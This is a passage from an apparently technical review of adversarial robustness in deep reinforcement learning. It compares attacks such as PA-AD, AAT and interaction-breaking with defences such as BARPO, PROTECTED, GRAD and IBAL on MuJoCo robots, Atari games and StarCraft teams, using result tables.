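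Their example has two states and two actions, and about a third of starting policies end at a poor stationary point. A similar problem with invented numbers shows how this happens. A robot is outside or inside a building and can stop or advance. Outside, stopping earns 6 and ends the episode, while advancing takes the robot inside. Inside, advancing earns 10 and stopping earns nothing, and both end the episode. Nine episodes in ten start outside, and the adversary can report either place as the robot's location. Advancing is best in both places, so the 2024 assumption holds.

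| Policy | Natural return | Return under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in both places | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Stop outside, advance inside | 6.4 | 0 |
| Advance in both places | 10 | 10 |

Ordinary training progresses from the policy in the first row to the second and then to the third. The second policy performs very badly under attack because the adversary reports "inside" when the robot is outside, making it advance, and "outside" when it is inside, making it stop and earn nothing.

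Gradient ascent, which takes small steps, also fails. Suppose the robot always stops at first, and training raises its probability of advancing when the report is "inside" to 0.1. The natural return rises to 5.5, but the attacked return falls to 4.86. If training instead raises the probability to 0.1 for both reports, the reports no longer affect the robot's behavior. But the robot now sometimes advances from outside, giving up a reward of 6, and then stops inside, so its return is 5.05. Every small change lowers the attacked return, so the return stays at 5.4.

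Only policies that advance with the same probability whatever the report are immune to attack here. As that probability rises from 0 ("always stop") to 1 ("always advance"), the return dips to about 4.9 and then climbs to 10. Adversarial training leads to "always stop" from any starting policy whose two probabilities of advancing, one for each report, add up to less than 0.49. If starting policies are spread evenly, this happens to about 12 per cent of them. Ordinary training reaches a return of 10 from every starting policy.

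### BARPO: an adversary that seeks change instead of harm

BARPO, the method of Li, Lv and colleagues, weakens the adversary by giving it a different goal. Its general form has two levels:

$$\max_{\theta}\ V^{\pi_\theta\circ\nu(\theta)} \quad \text{with} \quad \nu(\theta)=\arg\max_{\nu} G(\pi_\theta,\nu)$$

The superscript means policy π_θ acts on the readings supplied by ν. Setting G to the agent's loss gives worst-case training, and a ν that always shows the true state gives ordinary training. BARPO sets G to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's outputs for the true and false readings, so the adversary looks for the largest change in behaviour, whether or not that change does harm. SA-PPO penalises the same divergence, whereas BARPO makes the agent act on the readings that maximise it.

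In the building example, this adversary reports the wrong place whenever the robot treats the two reports differently, even when the false report helps the robot. Because the reports are always reversed, the robot can learn to rely on them. It first learns to advance on the report "outside", which it receives when it is inside. This raises its return from 5.4 to 6.4. Learning to advance on the other report as well raises the return to 10 and makes the robot immune to any adversary, since it then advances whatever the report.

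On the MuJoCo robots, BARPO finds the false readings with a noisy gradient search and adds the ordinary PPO objective with an adjustable weight. Li, Lv and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and reported the median one. The table gives natural return, then the lowest return under six attacks.

| Robot | Plain PPO | SA-PPO | Worst-case training with ordinary objective | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
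| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,390 / 1,185 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BARPO achieves higher natural and robust returns than pure worst-case training on all four robots. On HalfCheetah, for example, both returns are about three times as high, so most of the natural return that worst-case training lost there could have been kept without reducing robustness.

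Some gains in natural or attacked return still come with a loss in the other. Adding the ordinary objective to worst-case training more than tripled Ant's natural return but lowered its attacked return by 28 per cent. Compared with that combination, BARPO's natural return is 7 per cent lower and its attacked return is more than twice as high. Within BARPO, adding the ordinary objective raised Walker2d's natural return from about 4,270 to 4,732 but lowered its attacked return from about 3,470 to 2,699 (the starting figures are inferred from reported percentages). On Hopper and Ant, it raised both returns.

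Without attack, BARPO's return was 4 per cent lower than plain PPO's on HalfCheetah and 7 per cent lower on Ant, but higher on the other two robots. BARPO's natural return on HalfCheetah is 32 per cent lower than that of the stronger plain PPO agent in the ATLA paper.

BARPO's agents still lose between 34 and 64 per cent of their natural return under attack, whereas in theory the optimal robust policy would lose nothing if attacks never changed the best action. The experiments cannot show whether training has still not found that policy or whether attacks at these budgets do change the best action.

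### Keeping a share of the reward within reach

In January 2026, Schott and colleagues proposed limiting the adversary by what it leaves the agent able to achieve. An attack ξ is *α-reward-preserving* if, after every action a in every state s, an agent adapted to the attack could still earn at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\left(Q_{\text{natural}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right)$$

Q_natural is the best return possible without attack, and Q_worst is the best possible against the strongest attack. If these are 100 and 20, and α = 0.6, the attack must be weak enough that the agent can still achieve a return of 20 + 0.6 × (100 − 20) = 68. In the narrow bridge example, this limit permits strong attacks on open ground but only weak ones on the bridge.

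The value of α also determines how much natural return the agent should give up for safety. A safer route becomes preferable roughly when its advantage under the worst permitted attack exceeds α/(1 − α) times its disadvantage in normal conditions. With α = 0.6, the factor is 1.5, so a detour that loses 10 points in normal conditions is worth taking if it saves more than 15 in the worst case. With α = 0.3, the factor is 0.43, and saving 5 points is enough.

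If the strongest attack makes every route end equally badly, no detour improves the worst case. The best policy under the limited attack is then the best ordinary policy. This is the same agreement as in the 2024 result, but it comes from restricting the training adversary rather than from an assumption about the task. An agent trained this way can learn to recover from false readings, but it will not learn to avoid dangerous routes.

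The best returns in this definition are unknown for a neural network, so Schott and colleagues replace the ideal agent with a slowly updated copy of the current one and train critics to predict its return at different attack strengths. At each step, the program tests 40 strengths and finds the largest that keeps the required share of the return. It then draws the actual strength at random, with only 1 per cent of draws exceeding this limit. The average draw is about a fifth of the limit, so most training attacks are much weaker than α alone would suggest.

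They tested the method on HalfCheetah with three training seeds. They trained an ordinary SAC agent for 20 million steps, then for another 30 million under gradient attacks on its observations. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good returns across the attack strengths tested, and 0.6 did best. With α = 0.6, the agent got higher returns than agents trained at random attack strengths, both without attack and at every strength tested. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well at that strength but poorly at much weaker or stronger ones. Under other attacks, some of these agents slightly outperformed the new method at particular strengths.

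These tests support adapting the attack's strength over fixing it, but they involve one robot and no learned adversary. Schott and colleagues also did not compare the method with SA-PPO, ATLA or BARPO. They limited the total size of the disturbance instead of the change to each reading, so the method's scores cannot be compared with those of the other three.

### Choosing a policy during use

Each of these methods produces a single policy for use both with and without attacks. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) instead train several policies, and the agent chooses among them during use. In the example with places A and B, a single policy's natural and attacked returns can add up to at most 1. An agent that switches between the ordinary policy and "always left" can earn 1 when there is no attack and 0.5 when there is, once it has learned which situation it is in.

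Their method, PROTECTED, keeps only *non-dominated* policies. A policy is dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. Suppose one policy earns 100 without attack and 20 under attack, and another earns 60 in both cases. A third policy that earns 70 and 35 is dominated, because a coin toss between the first two earns 80 and 40 on average. A policy that earns 85 and 45 is not dominated, because a mixture of the first two that also earns 85 without attack earns only 35 under attack.

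The program trains each new policy together with an attacker. The policy learns to earn a high return under the attack, while the attacker learns to maximise the new policy's lead over the best policy already in the set. The attacker therefore looks for conditions that the set does not yet handle well, rather than simply trying to do as much damage as possible.

During use, the agent draws one policy at the start of each episode and observes the total reward. An algorithm called EXP3 then raises the probability of policies that have done well. With K policies and T episodes of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, the expected average shortfall from the best single policy in the set is at most

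$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}$$

For five policies and 800 episodes of 1,000 steps each, this is about 200 points out of a possible 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many episodes. In practice, the agent identified the best policy within 800 episodes.

The set has to contain a good policy for each attack, which in theory can require an enormous number of policies. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than 2^H policies leaves a substantial gap, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With ten steps, that is 1,024 policies. The robot tasks needed far fewer. On Hopper, the return under the PA-AD attack was 2,675 with three policies, 2,896 with five and 2,910 with seven.

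The table gives the natural return and the lowest return under four attacks: random noise, robust Sarsa, the learned attack and PA-AD.

| Robot | PA-ATLA | WocaR-RL | PROTECTED, five policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,449 / 1,529 | 3,616 / 2,390 | 3,652 / 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,178 / 2,248 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,289 / 3,840 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,469 / 2,986 | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

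PROTECTED leads on both measures on every robot, although its leads under attack on Hopper and HalfCheetah are small compared with the variation between episodes. On HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL did better under the learned attack, with 5,365 against 5,089.

This comparison has no plain PPO agent, so it does not directly measure the loss of natural return. Compared with the plain PPO results in the ATLA paper, PROTECTED earned almost the same return on HalfCheetah, 1 per cent more on Ant, 15 per cent more on Hopper and 41 per cent more on Walker2d. Switching between policies cannot explain the large gain on Walker2d, because the agent settles on one policy when it is not under attack. That policy was very good, perhaps because training five policies gives five chances to find a fast way of walking.

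Liu and colleagues also tested intermittent attacks on Ant. PA-AD attacks alternated with quiet periods or switched on and off at random, and PROTECTED had a higher average return than PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL throughout. But an agent that adapts this way needs an accurate reward signal after every episode, and it may need hundreds of episodes to recognise an attack. That delay is acceptable for a simulated robot but not for a car, which may crash in the first episode. Training PROTECTED also takes about twice as long as training PA-ATLA or WocaR-RL.

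## What do stronger attacks do to defended single agents?

When Zhang and colleagues tested ATLA in 2021, their six types of attack never lowered the Ant agent's return below 3,765. Another attack, published later that year, lowered it to 220 with the same budget.

A defended agent can fail under a new attack for three reasons. The attack may search the permitted disturbances better than the training adversary did, so the published return under attack was too high. It may have a larger budget, or it may disturb the agent in a way the budget does not describe, such as rotating the whole image. Only a better search within the same budget shows that the defence was weaker than its published score.

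### PA-AD: a director and an actor

ATLA's adversary, SA-RL, chooses a shift for every value in the agent's observation at every step, which is 111 numbers for Ant and 28,224 for an Atari game played from four 84-by-84-pixel frames. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* makes this search smaller. A false observation ŝ harms the agent only through the action it provokes, so showing ŝ in state s has the same effect as replacing the output π(· | s) with π(· | ŝ). An attacker can therefore learn which action to provoke, which takes only eight numbers for Ant, and then calculate the false observation.

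The method, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), repeats four steps:

1. The director, a network that learns by reinforcement, receives the true state s and outputs a target action â.
2. The actor, which does not learn, uses the gradients of the agent's network to find the permitted reading whose action comes closest to the target.
3. The agent acts on this reading, and the environment returns the reward r and the next state s′.
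4. The director stores (s, â, −r, s′) and learns from it with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO.

For continuous actions, the actor solves

$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \|\pi(\hat{s})-\hat{a}\|$$

In the two-unit network from the interval bounds example, the true torque was 0.6, and false readings within the budget could move it to any value from 0.4 to 0.8. If the director's target is −1, the actor shows x₂ = 0.2, which produces a torque of 0.4. In a game with a short list of moves, the director picks a move, and the actor searches for the image that gives that move the largest lead over the others.

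Like SA-RL, the director plans ahead, because the strongest attack sometimes lets the agent take a good action. In the earlier example of two routes home, an attack that always suppresses the preferred action would send an ordinary agent down the safer route. A planning attacker lets the agent take its preferred route and attacks when it is beside the bomb. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* proves that several of the older attacks can fail in this way. It also proves that PA-AD finds the strongest adversary if the director and the actor both solve their problems exactly, though in practice they only approximate the solutions.

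Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs access to the agent's network, but it learns much faster when observations are large. On Pong, with a perturbation budget of 0.0002 (about a twentieth of one brightness level), PA-AD cut an undefended deep Q-learning agent's score from 21 to −21. SA-RL, trained for the same number of steps, only cut it to 20. PA-AD's advantage is less consistent on robots with small observations. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL reduced plain PPO's return to −660, while PA-AD reduced it to −356.

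### ATLA's returns under the new attack

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* tested the full version of ATLA, with memory and the smoothness regulariser, at the budgets used in ATLA's training. It also tested PA-ATLA, which replaces SA-RL with PA-AD in ATLA's training loop. The table gives the average return over 50 episodes, first under SA-RL, then under PA-AD.

| Robot | SA-PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
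| Hopper | 1,076 / 856 | 1,772 / 1,232 | 1,529 / 2,521 |
| Walker2d | 2,908 / 1,042 | 3,663 / 1,224 | 3,450 / 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 / 2,512 | 5,058 / 2,576 | 4,872 / 3,840 |
| Ant | 2,511 / −1,296 | 3,765 / 220 | 3,694 / 2,986 |

PA-AD lowers the returns of the ATLA agents more than any of the six earlier attacks. Compared with the lowest return under those attacks, the return under PA-AD is 30 per cent lower on Hopper, 46 per cent lower on HalfCheetah, 62 per cent lower on Walker2d and 94 per cent lower on Ant. SA-RL's search is hardest on Ant because it has 111 readings to shift, so ATLA's agent there probably trained against weak adversaries.

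ATLA still gives some protection, since PA-AD reduces plain PPO to −2,580 on Ant. But on Walker2d, ATLA's worst return is now only 420 points above plain PPO's 804, and its return without an attack is 630 points below plain PPO's. ATLA therefore raises average return on Walker2d only if more than 60 per cent of episodes are attacked. With the 2021 attacks, that threshold was 23 per cent.

The new returns also change how ATLA compares with the agents that Li, Lv and colleagues trained purely for the worst case, whose tests already included PA-AD. On the 2021 figures, ATLA was more robust on all four robots. With PA-AD included, its return is far lower on Ant (220 against 1,648) and slightly lower on Walker2d (1,224 against 1,270).

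### Training on PA-AD

Training against the stronger adversary, as PA-ATLA does, recovered much of the lost return. PA-ATLA's worst return across the attacks tested is higher than ATLA's on all four robots, by 297 points on Hopper and 2,766 on Ant. Its natural return is also 2 to 9 per cent higher.

PA-ATLA scores 71 to 243 points lower than ATLA under SA-RL, the attack that ATLA trained on. Each difference is only about two standard errors, but all four are in the same direction. On Hopper, SA-RL is also the most damaging attack on PA-ATLA, with a return of 1,529 against 2,521 under PA-AD, the attack that PA-ATLA trained on. PA-AD therefore did not reveal a weakness that lets SA-RL lower the return by nearly 1,000 more points.

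*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* ranks the agents by their average return across attacks, which hides this weakness. On Hopper, PA-ATLA averages 2,704 and ATLA averages 2,245, a lead of 459 points. But an attacker who can choose would use the most harmful attack, and when each agent is scored under the attack that harms it most, PA-ATLA's lead shrinks to 297 points.

### Attacks that change slowly

SA-RL and PA-AD can push a reading to its upper limit at one step and to its lower limit at the next. Real disturbances usually change more slowly. Wind that blows from the left now will probably still blow from the left a fraction of a second later. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore added a second limit. If p_t is the disturbance at step t, a *temporally coupled* attack must satisfy

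$$\|p_t\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\| \le \bar{\epsilon}$$

They usually set the second limit to a fifth of the first. With the Hopper's budget of 0.075, each disturbance could then differ from the last by at most 0.015, so a reading's error would take ten steps to move from one extreme to the other.

Despite this restriction, coupled attacks did a lot of damage to agents trained with existing defences. A robot trained with WocaR-RL, a defence developed by several of the same researchers, stayed fairly stable under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side under coupled ones. A steady push in one direction can be harder to balance against than pushes that alternate and partly cancel.

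Every coupled attack is also a permitted ordinary attack, so a perfect ordinary adversary would do at least as much damage, but the learned ones did less. When Liang and colleagues loosened the second limit in tests on WocaR-RL, the agent's return rose, even though the attacker kept all its earlier options and gained new ones. They suggest that the limit helps the attacker learn by leaving it fewer disturbances to search. The coupled attack therefore exposed weaknesses that WocaR-RL already had within its ordinary budget.

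### GRAD: training against a mixture

Their defence, GRAD (game-theoretic response approach for adversarial defense), keeps a collection of agents and a collection of adversaries. It adapts an existing algorithm for large games, policy space response oracles:

1. Run every agent against every adversary and record the average returns in a table.
2. Treat the table as a game, and calculate a mixture of agents and a mixture of adversaries such that neither side would gain by switching to another mixture.
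3. Train a new agent against adversaries drawn from their mixture, and a new adversary against agents drawn from theirs.
4. Add both to the collections and start again.

In the leaning game described earlier, training the agent and the adversary in turns kept cycling through the same policies. Once GRAD's collections contain both leans and both pushes, the table's solution is for the agent to use each lean half the time and the adversary to use each push half the time, and no new policy can improve on that. RAP also trains against several adversaries, but it picks them with equal probability and trains a single agent.

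Liang and colleagues proved that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed length, there are finitely many actions, and each new policy is close to the best reply. In the worst case, it must add every deterministic policy before reaching that equilibrium. The proof does not cover their robots, whose actions are continuous torques.

GRAD was tested on the usual four robots and a simulated humanoid. Ten agents were trained with each method, and the one with median robustness was selected. New adversaries were then trained from scratch against that agent, so the attacks were adaptive. Under coupled attacks on observations, GRAD's average return was 45 per cent above the strongest baseline's. The baselines included a version of PA-ATLA also trained on coupled attacks, so familiarity with the attack does not explain the whole lead. GRAD's natural returns were comparable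 to the baselines'.

GRAD also scored highest when the adversary altered actions. On the humanoid, it beat WocaR-RL and the two action-robust methods of Tessler and colleagues by 17 per cent under ordinary attacks and 40 per cent under coupled ones. When a coupled adversary disturbed both observations and actions, GRAD led by at least 10 per cent on every robot.

Longer training may explain part of these margins. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and 20 million on the two larger robots, while the ATLA baselines trained for 2 or 10 million, depending on the robot.

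### A transformer that learns from recorded attacks

A more recent attack, AAT (advantage-based adversarial transformer), uses recent states, actions and disturbances to generate the next disturbance. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained the transformer on 40,000 recorded episodes in which simpler attacks had disturbed an agent. The model processes the recent history in three windows, of 5, 10 and 20 steps, to capture both sudden changes and longer trends.

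Many of the recorded attacks were weak, so simply imitating them would produce a weak attacker. AAT therefore estimates the *advantage* A of each disturbance, which is how much more harm it did than expected in that situation. It then generates disturbances like those with a high advantage, wherever they occurred in the recordings. Because some estimates are far too large, AAT compresses them:

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1+\lambda|A|}$$

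With λ = 0.1, an estimate of 10 becomes 5, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes only 9.9.

On Pong, He and colleagues attacked policies protected by three kinds of defence: adversarial training, the smoothness regulariser of Zhang and colleagues, and a defence computed by solving a game between agent and attacker. They applied each defence to four learning algorithms. The table shows the average score across the four algorithms. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

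| Defence | No attack | Fast gradient sign | PA-AD | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 19.7 | 18.2 | −5.9 | −9.6 |
| Smoothness regulariser | 19.5 | 18.7 | −2.9 | −5.6 |
| Game solution | 18.8 | 16.8 | −6.4 | −7.7 |

The simple gradient attack of 2017 barely affected the defended policies, but they lost most games under PA-AD and AAT. AAT was the most damaging attack in 8 of the 12 combinations of defence and learning algorithm. The defences still helped, since undefended policies averaged −20.4 under AAT. ATLA was not among the defences tested.

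According to He and colleagues, AAT succeeds because of the links between successive disturbances. But Zhang and colleagues had proved that the worst adversary for a policy that reacts only to its current input needs to know only the current state, so memory should not be essential against these policies. AAT's lead over PA-AD is therefore better evidence that PA-AD had not found the worst attack than that an attacker needs memory.

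The attack budget also differed from the one these defences usually train with. He et al. limited the total size of the disturbance, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, to 1.5. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is enough to turn two pixels from black to white. The usual Atari budget allows all 28,224 pixel values to change by one brightness level, which comes to only 0.66 by the same measure. A policy trained at the usual budget would therefore face larger and more concentrated disturbances than any in its training.

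Cleaning the image before the policy receives it worked better than any of the three defences. With a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, the policies scored 3.0 to 4.3 under AAT. With MimicDiffusion, which reconstructs the image using a generative model, they scored 4.5 to 7.1. An attacker that accounted for the cleaning step might lower these scores.

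### Rotated, blurred and brightened screens

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested image changes that require no knowledge of the agent: changes in brightness and contrast, compression artefacts, a slight change of perspective, blur, rotation, and a shift of the whole image. The changes were small. On Pong, for example, Korkmaz rotated the image by 3 degrees or shifted it by one or two pixels.

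The defended agents, SA-DQN and RADIAL, were trained with double deep Q-learning on Pong and BankHeist, a game of robbing banks in a maze. The table shows the percentage of the possible loss in score that each change caused. A value of 0 means the score did not change, and 100 means it fell to the game's minimum.

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: ordinary | Pong: SA-DQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
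|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 88.1 | 95.9 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Compression artefacts | 96.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| Perspective | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Blur | 0.3 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 80.5 | 90.1 | 100.0 |
| Rotation | 100.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Shift | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

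These results do not support Korkmaz's conclusion that ordinary training produces more robust policies than adversarial training. Nearly every change ruined the performance of all three kinds of agent, so the test could not show which was most robust. The one large difference favours a defence, since blur on BankHeist hardly affected SA-DQN but ruined the ordinary agent's performance.

Tests that varied the size of each change provide better evidence. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made an adversarially trained policy fail almost completely, while the ordinary policy lost hardly any performance. Korkmaz found the ordinary policies more robust across a wide range of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression settings.

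Korkmaz argues that calculated attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, so training on them leaves a policy exposed to broad changes such as brighter light. SA-DQN coped with blur on BankHeist, which fits this explanation because blur removes fine detail. But compression also removes fine detail, and the same agent lost 96 per cent of its possible score when images were compressed.

These results refute the idea that an agent trained to withstand pixel changes within a fixed budget will cope with any change that looks small to a person. On Pong, all six changes were less noticeable than a calculated attack, according to a standard measure of how different two images look to people. The results do not refute the narrower aim of SA-DQN and RADIAL, which is to keep the agent's choice stable when no pixel changes by more than the budget. Shifting the picture by one pixel can far exceed that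 budget, because it can turn a black pixel white at the edge of an object, a change of 255 brightness levels when the usual budget is one.

How much this matters depends on where the images come from. A program that receives the game's screen directly will never get a rotated picture, but a robot with a camera will often see tilted views and changing light, probably far more often than it faces a calculated attack. If adversarial training makes the robot's policy more sensitive to light, tests of natural return in fixed lighting would miss this drawback of the defence.

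### Sorting the failures by cause

The table sorts the failures by their most likely cause. It includes one from the earlier tests of Advis.

| Failure | Most likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ATLA under PA-AD | Weak training adversary | Budget and kind of disturbance were the same as in training |
| PA-ATLA on Hopper under SA-RL | Weak training adversary | PA-AD missed a more harmful attack within the same budget |
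| WocaR-RL under coupled attacks | Underestimated worst case | Coupled attacks already lie within the ordinary budget |
| Advis on Walker2d at a budget of 0.1 | Larger budget | Return fell from 3,190 to 910 as the budget doubled |
| Atari agents on brighter screens | Larger budget | An equal change to every pixel fits within a larger budget of the usual kind |
| Atari agents on rotated or shifted screens | Different form of disturbance | A few pixels change by far more than any small budget allows |
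| Pong policies under AAT | Unclear | Attack method, size and shape of the disturbance may all have differed from training |

WocaR-RL trains no adversary, so its failure comes from the calculation it uses instead. The brightness failure comes from adding 3.1 levels to every pixel, which is an ordinary attack at about three times the usual Atari budget rather than a new kind of disturbance.

The right remedy depends on why the defense failed. A stronger training adversary helps when the old one searched badly, as the PA-ATLA results show. It would not have prepared the Atari agents for a rotated screen, because no attack within their training budget resembles a rotation. Training with a larger budget could help with brighter screens, but it may lower returns when disturbances are mild, as Schott and colleagues found for HalfCheetah agents trained at one fixed attack strength. Agents would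 have to train on rotated and shifted screens to handle them, so the designer has to anticipate these changes.

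## What do new adversaries do to defended teams and game players?

In tests from 2026, teams that WALL had trained against the Wolfpack attack won 92 per cent of their StarCraft battles under that attack, but only 14 per cent under a new kind. Similarly, a simulated runner and a superhuman Go program were each defended against an opponent that had exploited one weakness, but then lost to a new opponent that exploited another.

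### Hiding teammates from each other

The Wolfpack attack and ROMANCE's attackers choose actions with a low value for the team. The attack in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which does not use values, splits the agents at random into two groups, G₁ and G₂, and hides each group from the other. It also makes G₁'s actions as unrelated as possible to what G₂ is doing.

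The attack needs a measure of how strongly one group influences the other. It uses *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another and is zero if the two are unrelated. The influence of G₂'s actions on G₁ has two parts:

$$I\left(o^{G_1}_{t+1}, a^{G_1}_t;\ a^{G_2}_t \mid \tau_t\right) = I\left(o^{G_1}_{t+1};\ a^{G_2}_t \mid a^{G_1}_t, \tau_t\right) + I\left(a^{G_1}_t;\ a^{G_2}_t \mid \tau_t\right)$$

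Here o stands for a group's next observations, a for its actions and τ for the history so far. The first term on the right is large when G₂'s actions change what G₁ sees next, for example when a teammate walks into view. The second is large when the groups coordinate, for example by shooting at the same enemy.

The attack reduces the first term by setting some of each agent's readings to zero. A network learns to predict each reading from the history, the agent's own action and a teammate's action. If the prediction gets much worse when the teammate's action is replaced with one from another moment, the reading carries information about that teammate. On 8m, a battle of eight soldiers against eight, each agent receives 80 readings, including five for each teammate. With one agent in G₁ and seven in G₂, the attack set to zero exactly the 35 readings that describe the lone agent's seven teammates.

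To reduce the second term, a second network predicts G₂'s actions, with and without knowing what G₁ does. For each action open to an agent in G₁, the attack computes how far that action would shift the prediction:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(a^{G_2} \mid a^{G_1}, \tau)\ \|\ p(a^{G_2} \mid \tau)\right)$$

The attack then forces the action that shifts the prediction least. As an invented example, suppose the predicted probability that a soldier in G₂ will shoot is 0.6. If the medical unit in G₁ heals, the prediction rises to 0.9, a divergence of 0.226. If the medical unit retreats, the prediction rises only to 0.62, a divergence of 0.001, so the attack makes it retreat.

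The recorded battles show the same behaviour. On 8m the attack made soldiers fall back from the front, and on MMM it drove the medical unit away from the soldiers it should have healed. Attacks that minimise values often moved their victims back and forth instead. One likely reason is that QMIX estimates values reliably for good actions but not for poor ones.

### Training a divided team

Interaction-breaking adversarial learning (IBAL) trains a QMIX team under this attack. At the start of each episode, the program draws the size of G₁ between 0 and K, where K is at most half the team, and then picks its members at random. It also draws the probability that the attack replaces G₁'s actions at each step. This probability is at least 1/K, and its upper limit grows by 10 per cent whenever the team is winning at least 80 per cent of its battles, so the attack gets stronger as the team improves.

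Three of the four researchers who developed WALL also worked on IBAL, and they compared the two on the six maps from the WALL experiments. Each defence began with a QMIX team that had trained normally for 1 million steps, then trained it for 10 million more. The table gives the average percentage of battles won across the six maps. "ATLA" is a QMIX team trained against a PPO adversary that disturbs the readings of one random agent at each step. In the last column, there is no attack, but one random team member is disabled for the whole battle.

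| Training method | No attack | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One agent disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 97 | 68 | 40 | 6 | 25 |
| ATLA | 97 | 68 | 63 | 11 | 27 |
| ERNIE | 97 | 72 | 55 | 7 | 29 |
| ROMANCE | 98 | 89 | 64 | 14 | 40 |
| WALL | 98 | 92 | 92 | 14 | 38 |
| IBAL | 99 | 93 | 86 | 86 | 80 |

Under the interaction-breaking attack, the win rates of WALL and ROMANCE are only 8 percentage points higher than that of a team with no defence. On 3m, a battle of three soldiers against three, WALL teams won 83 per cent of battles under Wolfpack and none under the interaction-breaking attack.

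The interaction-breaking attack disturbs observations, which the Wolfpack attack used in WALL's training does not. It can also alter actions far more often, because it has no limit on attack steps, while Wolfpack has a fixed number per battle. In the tests, it replaced G₁'s actions with probability 1/K at every step. On the three smallest maps, K is 1, so the attacker controls one agent for the entire battle. On 3m, that leaves two soldiers to fight three enemies without being able to see their third teammate.

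WALL's protection clearly does not extend to this situation. But the two attacks differ too much in strength for the comparison to show that cutting influence is a better way to choose harmful actions than minimising value. Testing that would require giving both attackers the same number of steps and the same access to observations.

ATLA scores low for a similar reason. Its adversary adds a limited disturbance to one agent's readings, which trains the policy to cope with slightly wrong positions. The new attack erases everything an agent knows about some of its teammates, and ATLA does not train the policy to fight without that information.

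### Missing and wounded teammates

None of the methods trained with disabled agents, so the last column is a fairer comparison. IBAL wins 80 per cent of these battles and ROMANCE, the next best, wins 40. On 2s3z, where five units fight five, IBAL wins 82 per cent and no other method wins more than 8. WALL gives no protection on 1c3s5z, where it wins 80 per cent of battles and plain QMIX wins 81.

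The test resembles IBAL's training, because a teammate that retreats out of sight is almost as useless as a disabled one. The researchers also chose IBAL's main settings, such as K and the number of erased readings, based on results with one agent disabled. IBAL's lead is smaller when the disturbance is less like its training. When every unit starts with 15 per cent less health, IBAL wins 88 per cent of battles, WALL 79 and plain QMIX 66.

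IBAL teams seem to reorganise when a member fails. On MMM, after the attack drove the medical unit away, wounded soldiers walked over to it, let it heal them and returned to the fight. When the medical unit was disabled and could not heal, the wounded fell back while healthier soldiers held the front.

No method could win on the four smaller maps after losing two agents. On the two larger maps, IBAL won 71 and 58 per cent of such battles, compared with 50 and 27 per cent for WALL.

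### What IBAL gains and costs

Each method is best against its own attack. Under Wolfpack, WALL wins 92 per cent of battles and IBAL 86. However, WALL's worst weakness in these tests is more severe than IBAL's. Each method's lowest win rate under any attack on each map, averaged across maps, is 81 per cent for IBAL and 14 for WALL.

On 3m, a random attack hurt IBAL most. It added noise to one agent's readings and sometimes forced a random action, reducing IBAL to 62 per cent, compared with 70 per cent under Wolfpack and 78 per cent under the interaction-breaking attack. Since random disturbances did more damage than three attacks designed to do harm, those attacks are probably far from the worst case. The test attacks used different random seeds from the training attacks, but the paper does not describe training a new attacker against the finished IBAL team, so IBAL's scores have the same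 limitation as WALL's did a year earlier.

On the six standard maps, IBAL's natural win rate is slightly above plain QMIX's, but both are near 100 per cent. SMACv2, a harder version of the benchmark, leaves more room for a difference. It changes the unit types and starting positions from battle to battle, so a team cannot rely on one learned formation. The table gives natural win rates, with standard deviations, in five-against-five battles.

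| Training method | Terran | Zerg | Protoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 61 ± 2 | 45 ± 11 | 55 ± 21 |
| QMIX with random actions | 72 ± 4 | 36 ± 2 | 59 ± 9 |
| ATLA | 66 ± 8 | 42 ± 2 | 59 ± 13 |
| IBAL | 78 ± 4 | 52 ± 11 | 77 ± 2 |

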